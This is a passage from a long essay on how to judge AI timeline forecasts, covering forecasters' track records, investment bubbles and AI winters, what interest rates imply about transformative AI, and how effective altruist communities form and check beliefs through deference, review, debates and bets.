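In March 2025 Amodei made a more precise forecast, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, the 90% figure was roughly true of some teams at Anthropic but clearly false of programming as a whole. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so his forecast looks early, not foolish, if it is limited to companies like his own, but he didn't state that limit at the time.

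Sceptics have made mistakes at least as large. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and progress has sped up since. Marcus was right that such systems would keep making things up, and he could say that the companies overcame the limits he described by adding other techniques. That defence is hard to assess because Marcus, like Kurzweil, gave no measure of what he meant. He also gave no date or test, so his claim is compatible with almost any amount of progress.

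Another of Marcus's judgments was easier to check. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon make the kind of mathematical breakthrough it has since made. According to Todd, Marcus called this "pure fantasy". OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months later. Calling the prediction unlikely would have been consistent with Todd's 7%, but calling it "fantasy" dismissed even that small chance.

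Williams thinks the believers have a better record on capabilities than many of their critics, and he is right on the evidence from 2025 and 2026. Marcus underestimated what AI would be able to do, whereas Hinton overestimated how quickly an AI ability would change an occupation. Hinton's error is more relevant to forecasts of a transformed economy.

### How far a good record carries over

These examples can't establish which side is wrong more often, because people remember them for being striking. A fair comparison needs a complete list of predictions, fixed in advance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is sceptical of much AI hype, published such a list on 1 January 2018, with dates running to 2050. He began grading it yearly in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). For each of five kinds of task, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) names one thing that it estimates AI has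 about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Over enough such pairs, AI will fail at more than about a fifth of the easier tasks if the forecaster is too optimistic, and succeed at more than about a fifth of the harder ones if the forecaster is too pessimistic.

Both authors still grade themselves. Kurzweil's 94% shows how unreliable self-grading can be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Todd all gave themselves poor marks, but Todd's support his case, because he has argued for years that AGI may come soon and he found that he had been too cautious. Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve more credit for publishing the 65%, since it made their scenario, *AI 2027*, look too fast.

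If an independent grader confirmed all of these results, Kokotajlo would have an excellent record of predicting AI a few years ahead, and it would be reasonable to give extra weight to his views on next year's models. But a forecaster can be right about a narrow question, as Dixon was about the price of phone lines, and still be wrong about a larger one. The AI Digest survey showed that people can forecast benchmarks equally well and still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

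Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote and graded *AI 2027* together, so they share its successes and failures. Yet in August 2026 their forecasts for the automation of coding were still years apart. Their shared record is little help in choosing between these forecasts, so a reader who trusts both men because of *AI 2027* still has to judge whose argument is better.

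## What investment bubbles and hype cycles can show

Many people check AI forecasts against the markets because investors lose money when they are wrong, while forecasters lose little. In late 2025, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicted that the bubble would pop and that this would be strong evidence against optimism about AI. American shares peaked on 6 October 2026. By 20 November, the chipmaker Nvidia had lost 47.5% of its value, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026).

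In a *bubble*, asset prices rise far above what later earnings justify, and a crash usually follows. People who call AI a bubble may be making any of three claims:

- AI companies are overpriced.
- AI is less useful than people believe.
- AGI is far off.

AI companies could be overpriced even if AI is very useful, because competition might pass most of the benefit to customers, or because profits might come late. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year will pay only about half as much for the same profits if they arrive seven years later. AI could also justify high share prices without being close to AGI. One commenter on the critic's post pointed out that models that made most office workers much more productive would be extremely valuable even if they couldn't work alone.

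### Railways, the internet and the AI winters

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, and by 1850 they had lost about two thirds of their peak value. Investors were right that railways would transform the country. Britain had about 2,000 miles of track in 1843 and more than 6,000 in 1850, and passengers and freight kept coming. But investors had badly overestimated how much profit so many new lines could make.

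Something similar happened with the internet. The Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took 15 years to regain its peak. Shares in Cisco, which sold much of the equipment that the internet ran on, took 25 years to regain theirs. Yet the number of internet users more than doubled between 2000 and 2005, and the crash proved a poor predictor of how many people would shop online.

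These cases prove that a crash can come just as a technology is succeeding, but not that this is typical. People remember railways and the internet because they succeeded, and bubbles in technologies that went nowhere are easier to forget.

AI has had its own booms and busts, and researchers call the busts *AI winters*. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI research had achieved far less than promised, and most public funding for British AI research soon ended. American military funders also cut back. Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules, but these proved expensive to maintain and failed on unfamiliar cases. The market for the specialised computers that ran many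 of them collapsed in 1987.

Anybody who took either AI winter as a sign that AGI was far off was right. In both, expectations and funding fell together, largely because researchers had found that their methods didn't work on bigger problems. That discovery was evidence that AGI was far off, and the loss of funding added little to it. The winters were much less useful for predicting which methods would eventually work. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, were out of favour for much of that time, and the lack of money probably delayed their development.

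### Do technologies follow the hype cycle?

The research firm Gartner has published its *hype cycle* since 1995. The curve shows expectations for a new technology rising to a peak as it attracts attention, falling into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recovering to a plateau of everyday use as people learn what the technology is good for. Sceptics about AI like to point to the peak, while believers can reply that a recovery follows the trough.

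Few technologies follow the hype cycle closely. In 2016 the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed the more than 200 technologies that had appeared on Gartner's yearly charts of emerging technologies and found that only a few had moved through the stages roughly as expected. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide use. Many others spread without a slump, and about six in ten of the technologies that do slump never recover. These counts are rough, partly because Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by judgment and sometimes rename or drop them.

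Gartner's hype cycle describes what people expect of a technology, and those expectations can fall while the technology improves. Gartner put generative AI at the peak of the cycle in 2023 and in the trough in 2025. Over the following year, AI improved faster than almost anyone had forecast.

### How a boom distorts forecasts

An AI company that convinces investors it is close to AGI can raise money more cheaply and hire people who want to be there when it is built. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in what Bomey calls the biggest such sale ever. Two weeks earlier, METR had reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Even if everyone was honest, a company about to sell shares has much more reason to help outsiders find encouraging results than discouraging ones.

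Companies also have reasons not to exaggerate. Investors can sue a company that misleads them when it sells shares, and talk of dangerous acceleration can attract regulators. Anthropic's public account of its progress in August was more modest than its private one. These mixed incentives are a reason to discount a company's claims about AGI, but not to assume that the opposite is true.

Excitement can also inflate figures that look like independent evidence. In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank warns that circular financing makes real demand for AI hard to gauge. Suppose a chipmaker lends an AI company $10 billion and the AI company spends it on chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, although no outside customer has paid for any AI. A forecast that extrapolates from those sales is therefore based partly on the chipmaker's own lending.

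Doubters also suffer professionally during a boom. The British fund manager Tony Dye refused to buy internet shares in the late 1990s, lost clients as prices kept rising, and left his job in early 2000, shortly before the crash proved him right. Sceptical investors who lose clients have less money to trade with, so prices reflect their doubts less than they should. After a crash, people are embarrassed to sound confident, so forecasts made in the following year may be too gloomy.

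### What a crash would show

Suppose somebody thinks there's a 30% chance that AGI is near. They think AI shares have a 40% chance of crashing if it is near and a 60% chance if it isn't. (All the probabilities in this calculation are illustrative.) The chance that AGI is near and shares crash is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. The chance that it isn't near and shares crash is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. After a crash, the probability that AGI is near is therefore

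0.12 / (0.12 + 0.42) = 22%.

This is a noticeable drop, but most plans that make sense at 30% still make sense at 22%. If shares don't crash, the same assumptions raise the probability to 39%. Anyone who counts a crash as evidence against AGI therefore has to count a lasting boom as evidence for it.

The critic disagrees that if a crash would be evidence against imminent AGI, the absence of a crash must be evidence for it, and compares investment to chess. If computers couldn't play chess competently, that would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, yet Deep Blue's success in the 1990s was hardly evidence for it. Evidence can be this lopsided, but only if a crash would be very unlikely with AGI near. If the chance of a crash were 2% with AGI near and 20% otherwise, a crash would lower the probability of imminent AGI from 30% to 4%, while the absence of one would raise it only to 34%. But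 2% is hard to defend, because railways and the internet both went through investment crashes and still transformed the economy.

The critic has a better argument in the reports of financial analysts, which by the critic's account don't mention AGI as a serious consideration. If share prices assume only that AI will be a useful office tool, and AI then disappoints even by that standard, AGI does look further off. This argument works only when disappointment with AI itself causes the crash. The table below divides the 40% and the 60% by cause:

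| Cause of the crash | Chance if AGI is near | Chance if it isn't | Probability of near AGI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates, politics or scandal | 25% | 27% | 28% |
| Weak revenue, while models keep improving | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| Models stop improving | 2% | 13% | 6% |
| Any of these | 40% | 60% | 22% |

Higher interest rates can bring down share prices even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. Investors who want an 8% return will pay 25 times next year's profit (1 / (0.08 − 0.04)) for a company that pays out all its profits and whose profits grow by 4% a year. If they want 9%, they will pay only 20 times, a fifth less.

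If models stopped improving, that would be much stronger evidence against near AGI than a fall in share prices, but forecasters would see it in test results, probably before investors reacted. A forecaster who had already lowered their estimate for that reason shouldn't lower it again when shares fall.

A crash could also delay AGI by making it harder to pay for data centres, though by the earlier calculation even a complete halt in the growth of computing power would slow progress by only about half. The probabilities in the table treat a crash only as evidence of how near AGI already was. After a crash caused by interest rates, someone might reasonably move their AGI date back by a year or two without changing their view of how hard AGI is to build.

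### Prices, debts and revenue in late 2026

By November 2026 several central banks had warned about AI investment. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* says that the prices of AI companies depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations". *美联储刚示警、欧央行又补刀* (潇湘, 2026), a Chinese news article about the review, says that big technology companies had also made commitments of more than $4 trillion that don't appear as debts on their balance sheets. It also says that almost everyone at the US Federal Reserve's October meeting discussed the risk that returns on AI investment would disappoint. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, gave a similar warning but added that AI investment was helping the British economy (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026).

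These warnings are about prices and debt. According to 潇湘, the ECB thinks that even if AI reshapes the world economy, the credit boom could well leave too many data centres and cause losses for investors. That would repeat what happened with the railways, and it's compatible with almost any date for AGI.

Revenue has grown very fast. Todd notes that by July, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined monthly revenue, multiplied by twelve, had passed $100 billion. *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue passed $100 billion for the first time. The critic's 2025 claim that generative AI could do little of practical or financial value for business customers is hard to maintain now that customers are paying this much.

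However, revenue isn't profit, and commitments of $4 trillion equal 40 years of the two AI companies' combined revenue at July's rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the commitments are spread over many years and much of the computing power will serve other customers. But AI revenue still has to keep growing very fast to pay for what companies have promised to buy.

Businesses that use AI have gained more slowly than those that sell it. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 39% of respondents said AI had any effect on their company's operating profit, and most of those attributed less than 5% of that profit to AI. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. This is good evidence against the idea that today's AI will rapidly transform the economy. It is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because an AI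 company could build AGI before most businesses work out how to use this year's models.

The sell-off had several causes. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5% after Democratic gains in the midterm elections raised fears of AI regulation and delays to data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Bomey also mentions tighter credit, doubts about AI spending, and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned. When Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, its shares rose 33% in a day. The S&P 500, a broader index, regained about $3 trillion of the $8 trillion it had lost. Huang's return did not change what AI could do, so prices can move this much without any news about AGI.

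In the same weeks, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The fall up to late November therefore fits mostly in the first row of the table and partly in the second. Using the invented figures, it should lower a 30% estimate by two points or slightly more.

OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). AI shares fell sharply on 4 December, while AP's *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026) reports that most shares outside technology rose. This suggests that investors were worried about AI in particular, not just the economy.

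Even so, one company's shortfall is weak evidence about demand for AI as a whole. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September, and some of OpenAI's customers may simply have switched. A long stall in the companies' combined revenue would be much more serious, and would count against the AI Futures Project's revenue-based forecast. Todd says his revenue forecast is the only one that may have been too optimistic. His median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

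### What interest rates imply

Share prices are hard to interpret because they depend on interest rates and on which companies will profit, as well as on how good AI will be. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose looking at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates instead. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and even less if they expect to be dead. If investors expected transformative AI, they would therefore demand higher rates to lend money, whether they thought it would go well or badly.

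The simplest version of the argument is an equation that economists call the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* measures how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. Growth of 30% gives a real rate of 31%. A risk of extinction raises *ρ*, so a 5% risk each year adds about five percentage points to the real rate.

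Investors are uncertain about AI, so the rate should depend on how likely they think transformative AI is. Suppose it either arrives in five years and raises growth from 1% to 30%, or doesn't arrive within ten. With the same values for *ρ* and *σ*, and ignoring extinction, the ten-year real rate would be:

| Chance of transformative AI in five years | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
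| 10% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 6.6% |

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Real interest rates have since risen, reaching 2.92% on ten-year US government bonds on 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). In the simple model, that corresponds to about a 12% chance of transformative AI in five years, assuming the rate would be 2% without AI. If government borrowing has raised that baseline to 3%, the implied chance is close to zero.

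Analysts disagree about why rates have risen. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links the rise to heavy borrowing by both AI companies and governments. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), by the economist Robin Brooks, blames government deficits, because long-term rates barely moved when AI shares fell in early November. But one week is a short test, and in October rates fell along with AI shares as investors bought safe bonds, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). So many things influence rates that nobody can tell from them whether investors put the chance of transformative AI arriving soon at zero or 10%. If the model is right, a 50% chance would be much easier to detect.

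Chow and colleagues support their model with evidence that real rates and growth move together. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have been followed by faster growth over the next ten years or more. They used surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries to calculate real rates for many more places, and found similar results. But none of these countries had anything close to 30% growth, so the model extrapolates far beyond its data.

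Several economists have questioned whether the prospect of transformative AI would raise rates at all:

- **New goods.** Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, argues that if AI creates much better products, a dollar may buy more happiness later than it does now, so people would save more. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could cancel the effect of growth, though not that of extinction risk.
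- **Inequality.** If the gains go mostly to people who own shares, everyone else may want safe savings even more. In the model of *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.
- **Government finances.** Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more, because tax revenue would grow much faster than spending. Investors would then accept lower rates on it.

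Competition for wealth could instead raise interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), people expect their wealth to determine their share of what AI produces, so they compete to save before transformative AI arrives. More saving would normally lower rates, but here lenders also want compensation for giving up their position in that competition, and one-year rates could reach 10% to 16%.

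Investors' reactions to AI news also fit the simple model badly. By the Ramsey rule, good news about AI progress should raise interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for AGI earlier.

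Under the standard model, those falls would mean that investors had lowered their growth forecasts or become less worried about an extreme outcome. Either would be a strange reaction to faster AI progress, so the objections about inequality and government finances look more plausible. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that the data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. If good news about AI can lower rates, low rates aren't good evidence that investors expect little from AI.

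The argument also concerns explosive growth, which may not follow quickly from AGI. If AGI arrived in 2029 but spread slowly and raised growth only from 1% to 2% over the next few years, real rates would rise by only one percentage point under the Ramsey rule. Low rates are therefore a bigger problem for people who expect the economy to grow 30% a year in the early 2030s. They can profit from that belief by betting on higher rates, and they need to explain why so few investors have done so.

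## How the communities form and check their beliefs

The communities that expect AGI soon have no market to penalise bad forecasts, so they depend heavily on their members to find one another's mistakes. Yarrow Bouchard, who once helped run a university effective altruism group, thinks they do this badly. She wrote *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (2025), the post that treated a crash as strong evidence against optimism about AI.

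### The charge of low standards

Effective altruism built its reputation on careful comparisons of how much good different charities do. Bouchard asks how such a movement came to accept forecasts based on "fake graphs and gut intuition". She is referring to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, whose scale of ability has no unit, and *AI 2027*, which relies on many guessed inputs. She suspects that many readers never realised how much of *AI 2027* was guesswork. In her view, very little of the movement's research on AGI could pass peer review, and the research that could pass makes much narrower claims than the ones people act on.

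Bouchard also thinks effective altruists hear too little from experts who disagree with them. In *Disciplined iconoclasm*, written a month earlier, she compares expert opinion to the stock market. Markets often misprice companies, yet few investors beat them, because finding even one mistake takes a lot of research. Experts are often wrong too, but an outsider who rejects their view improves on it only by correcting more errors than they introduce. She says many effective altruists have never heard that most AI experts doubt that scaling will lead to AGI, let alone learned why. She also says that some openly mock leading researchers, and that one prominent person answered a critical essay without reading it.

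These claims about what people have heard and how they behave are anecdotes. A commenter offered a counterexample from an interview in which Kokotajlo gave a 30% to 40% chance that current methods would stall within a few years. Bouchard replied that Kokotajlo expected researchers to overcome any such obstacle within another five to ten years, so his doubt barely affected his forecast. The two then assigned letter grades without a marking scheme. The commenter gave LessWrong an A, and the Effective Altruism Forum and academia an A− each. Bouchard gave LessWrong an F, academia an A+ and the forum roughly a B−, though she had already given effective altruists an F for their reasoning about AGI.

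Researchers could test the factual part of the charge by asking a random sample of effective altruists what most AI experts think about scaling, then having them state the experts' best argument in words the experts would accept.

Evidence about how the forum treats Bouchard is limited. Her page there lists 20 posts from October 2025 to October 2026, most of them about AI, and 19 have a positive score. Her post about the bubble drew 76 comments. People evidently read her posts, though a positive score is easy to get and doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Her criticism led to one correction in the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its expert panel. By her account, people dismissed and downvoted her until titotal backed her up. If so, the correction depended partly on who was asking for it, which is worrying, but this is a single case and we have only her account of it.

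### Is the critic overconfident too?

Several people who replied to Bouchard's *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* partly agreed with it. One thought that effective altruists overestimate how close AGI is and will lose credibility as a result, but that her evidence didn't justify her certainty. Another, who fears that some AI safety efforts do more harm than good, also thought she was too confident.

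Bouchard's own forecast makes this a serious objection. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, she wrote that her best guess for the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 might be below 1 in 10,000. Davidson's prior, with his preferred starting probability of 1 in 300, gives about a 1.9% chance of AGI in the seven years from 2026 to 2032. Moving from 1.9% to 1 in 10,000 requires evidence that favours "no AGI" by about 190 to 1. Bouchard has arguments, including a list of unsolved research problems, but by Sagan's maxim her claim needs extraordinary evidence too.

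A professional forecaster argued in the comments that if nobody can predict technology five years ahead, nobody can be very confident that AGI is far off. Bouchard accepted that her number was a guess and said she had given one only because discussions on the forum require it. She would rather talk about technical obstacles.

The forecaster also defended the use of judgment in general. If someone extends METR's trend to estimate when AI will match human programmers, then adds 15 months because benchmarks overstate AI's ability, the forecast becomes more subjective but probably more accurate. Bouchard replied that skill on benchmarks might never carry over to real work, just as no amount of skill at Go would enable AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, to bake a croissant. That possibility deserves some weight, but coding benchmarks are much closer to paid programming than Go is to baking,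 and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

A commenter called Jason separated two conclusions people might draw from the charge. One is that effective altruists should work much less on AI. The other is that their standards have slipped since ChatGPT, which could be true even if their priorities are right. Bouchard accepted that a community that threw out its weak work and started again might end up with the same priorities, but she said nobody could know until it did so.

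Some of the case for working on AI never depended on weak forecasts of imminent AGI. *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book by the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, allowed that AGI might be more than 50 years away and still took the risk seriously. It cited Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. A bug in *AI 2027* doesn't affect that argument, but it does weaken the case for expecting AGI by 2028, and people who gave up a doctorate because of that date have good reason to reconsider.

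Chappell worries more about people dismissing the risks of AI than exaggerating them. He thinks reckless dismissal is far more common, and compares it to climate change, where denial does more harm than exaggeration. He may be right about the public, but exaggeration can also do harm in a community whose members choose careers based on its forecasts.

### What the history of a belief can show

Bouchard blames LessWrong for the low standards. She thinks it teaches people to distrust universities, journals and the press and to trust the guesses of a small community instead. A commenter who was in Oxford when effective altruism began there, however, says its founders probably got their concern about AI from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked down the corridor.

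Another commenter, Linch, thought such histories were the wrong way to explain why effective altruists think AGI is reasonably likely. Linch argued that they think so mainly because the best available evidence supports it, and that nobody would explain why biologists believe in genes by describing who taught them. Bouchard replied that both kinds of explanation can be true at once, since a person may believe in evolution because it is correct and because she learned about it at school.

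Inferring that a belief is false from how people came to hold it is a mistake, known as the *genetic fallacy*. But how they came to hold it does affect how much weight others should give to the fact that they hold it. If a community would have come to expect AGI soon whatever the evidence, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. This does not affect the strength of its published arguments.

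Linch also argued that even without LessWrong or Bostrom, people trying to do good on a large scale would have noticed AI by 2025. The argument is plausible for the broad view that AI matters a great deal. Linch conceded that more specific beliefs might have turned out differently, and a forecast of AGI in 2028 is a very specific belief.

People also invent social and psychological explanations for beliefs too easily. Yudkowsky thought that a wish for respectability made Open Philanthropy's timelines too long, while Bouchard thinks that LessWrong's influence made effective altruists credulous about short ones. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a rationalist who writes as Valentine suggests that some people's dread of AI may come from distress in infancy. Disbelief has social causes too. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) recalls attending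 a talk by a left-wing critic of technology and asking why people who fear extinction have so little in common with people who protest against data centres. The audience laughed, which is no better evidence about AGI than a rationalist's dread.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Deferring to someone means adopting their view because you trust their judgment. This is often sensible, since few people have months to spend studying AI timelines. But it causes trouble when others count the borrowed view as new evidence.

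Suppose five people each have a piece of evidence that is twice as probable if AGI is near. If the five pieces are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to 2⁵, or 32 to 1. If all five people are repeating one source, the ratio is still only 2 to 1. Here is the effect on someone who begins with a 10% chance that AGI is near:

| Where the five people got their evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | The 10% becomes |
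|---|---|---|
| Five independent sources | 32 to 1 | 78% |
| Three share a source and two have their own | 8 to 1 | 47% |
| All five share a source | 2 to 1 | 18% |

From outside, the three cases look the same, because five people say that AGI is near in each.

Deference can also be circular. Suppose Ann forecasts AGI in 2030, and Bob, who would have said 2036, moves to 2033 out of respect for her. Ann notices that Bob's date has moved closer to hers and becomes more confident, though neither has learned anything about AI. She would have had some reason for more confidence if Bob had checked her calculations and found no mistake, since that makes an error less likely even without new evidence.

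The simplest way to keep readers from counting borrowed opinions twice is for people to say which part of a forecast is their own. For this reason, a forecaster quoted in *Broad timelines* usually publishes probabilities close to the ones they would hold without deferring to anybody. Deferring makes this forecaster's distribution wider, with a later median but also a higher chance of very early AGI. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* offers sample wordings, such as saying that you put your own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought, or that you adopted her dates.

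### Whom people deferred to in 2022

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong named up to three people they deferred to most on timelines. The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondents themselves, meaning that they relied on their own impression. Each was at least twice as common as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. Giving first choices more weight changed the order a little but not the general picture.

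Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Someone who deferred to all three may have thought they were drawing on several opinions while relying heavily on Bio Anchors. People who adopted Cotra's original dates also adopted her underestimate of algorithmic progress, which made them expect AGI too late. Deference makes people wrong in the same direction at the same time, but not always towards early dates.

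The survey has serious limits. Anyone could answer it, and people with their own views may have been more likely to do so. Respondents had to decide for themselves how much study made a view independent, and some may have claimed independence because it sounds impressive. One commenter suggested treating the results as a record of whom people say they defer to. The survey also didn't ask how much weight respondents gave to each person they named.

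It took place a month before ChatGPT came out, so it is a poor guide to whom people follow now. A new survey with a random sample could find out how many of the people who shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic had studied the report and how many had followed Lifland and Kokotajlo. Asking people what they would have believed without hearing anyone else's forecast would help especially.

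### The case that effective altruists think well

*Effective altruism has very good epistemics* (2026), a post by a blogger at the research organisation Forethought, gives a much more favourable account. ("Epistemics" is the community's word for how people form beliefs.) The blogger used to wonder whether anyone had properly checked the movement's main ideas, but became more confident after meeting its leading thinkers. MacAskill, for example, would raise strong objections to arguments the blogger had been considering for days. The blogger also cites as evidence that effective altruists worried about AI and pandemics before most people did, and defended overseas health aid before the American government cut it.

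The blogger's best evidence is that almost all effective altruists have concluded that claims about AI using alarming amounts of water are baseless, even though those claims would help anyone who wants to slow AI down. A community that believed whatever suited it would probably have accepted them.

The successful predictions are weaker evidence, because a supporter picked them after the fact. The only failure the post discusses at length is the movement's trust in Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor who turned out to be a fraud. The blogger points out that investors trusted him too. Warning about pandemics was sensible whether or not one came, given how many there have been. Seeing early that AI would matter is different from knowing when AGI will arrive. The blogger also admits that many effective altruists have taken implausible beliefs from the rationalists and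 hold them with extreme confidence, which is close to Bouchard's charge.

Commenters objected to other items on the list. The post counts *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a top priority, among the things effective altruists got right. But longtermism is largely a commitment to certain values, so citing it as evidence that the community reasons well assumes what the blogger wants to prove. On aid, critics had long complained that effective altruists neglected politics. A political decision then did more damage than their charities could repair, so that episode supports the critics at least as well as it supports the blogger.

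One commenter criticized the movement's habit of putting made-up numbers into a simple model and presenting the frightening result as a forecast. The commenter's example was *AI 2027*, which 80,000 Hours chose for the first video on a new channel and presented as based on research. Others replied that rough numbers are better than none if nobody pretends they are rigorous, and that readers ignore the caveats that authors list. But authors can make caveats hard to ignore. Another commenter said that a title such as "AI 2027–2047" would have helped, though it would still have understated the uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland each had more than 100 years between their 10th and 90th percentiles for the arrival of superintelligence.

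### What would catch more mistakes

In 2017 Muehlhauser recommended what he called *reasoning transparency*, in which authors open with their main conclusions, say which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. This takes authors some time and makes documents longer, but it shows critics where to look, as Cotra's warning about algorithmic progress did. It works only if somebody acts on what the author discloses, and people still deferred to Cotra more than to anybody else despite her warning.

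Bounties pay people to find errors. Titotal's $500 bounty for the errors in the *AI 2027* model was very cheap. A bounty works best for mistakes that anyone can verify, such as errors in code, and only if the code is public. It works less well for disputed assumptions, because the people who pay usually decide what counts as an error. Independent judges would cost more but would address complaints like Yudkowsky's about Open Philanthropy's contest.

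Academic peer review would bring in people who don't share the community's assumptions. An economist reviewing the first *AI 2027* model might have noticed that it didn't account for ideas getting harder to find. Reviewers are less likely to find a bug in the code, since they have limited time. *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* (Bouchard, 2026) proposes hiring outside experts directly. A mathematician replied that reviewing a paper had recently taken 10 to 15 hours, which would cost perhaps $300 to $500 per reviewer, and that journals usually take at least six months. At the recent rate of progress measured by METR, the length of task that AI can complete more than triples in that time. Organisations could avoid most of this delay by publishing a draft immediately and adding the reviews when they arrive.

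They would also have to listen to the reviewers. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of effective altruism, commented that Open Philanthropy had paid academics to review some of its reports but didn't always act on the less enthusiastic reviews. Publishing every review would make it harder to hide that some had been ignored. Informal criticism can be much faster than formal review. Bouchard's post originally recommended a reviewing service that she believed belonged to the publisher Wiley. A commenter discovered that it didn't, and she corrected the post about a day after publishing it.

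A structured debate assigns people to argue each side. *Request for comments EA projects evaluation platform* proposed a version for judging charitable projects, in which one referee describes a project's benefits and another its drawbacks and dangers. Each referee spends two to five hours on this, and the public then comments for about a week. For AGI forecasts, this would guarantee that sceptics are heard, with little effort. *Idea: Pay experts to provide detailed critiques* suggests paying outside experts to answer the main claims about AI risk point by point. The danger is that debates reward persuasiveness, and in the forecasting tournament that judged people on their method, more persuasive reasoning wasn't associated with better forecasts. Debates are probably more useful for finding out which observation would change each side's mind than for picking a winner.

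Bets make people commit to such an observation. Chappell would like to see more of them, though he doubts that losing one should make anyone rethink everything. In *Invitation for bets*, Bouchard notes that Anthropic's revenue grew 112-fold from 2023 to 2025, and that the same growth would bring it to $514 billion in 2027. She offered to bet $20 that revenue won't reach half of that. The bet is a fair test of this one extrapolation, but someone who expects AGI in 2029 could also take her side, so it is a poor test of AGI timelines.

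Valentine proposed that if the situation still felt "basically like it does today" in January 2028, people should pause and ask whether their focus on doom was a mistake. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. The aim was to stop people from saying year after year that AGI is just around the corner.

The main objection in 2025 was that most forecasts put AGI later than 2027. One commenter said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2027 would hardly surprise them. Others suggested 2032 or 2034 instead, because they expected growth in computing power to slow around 2030. Another pointed out that a quiet few years would be evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but hardly any evidence about how dangerous it will be.

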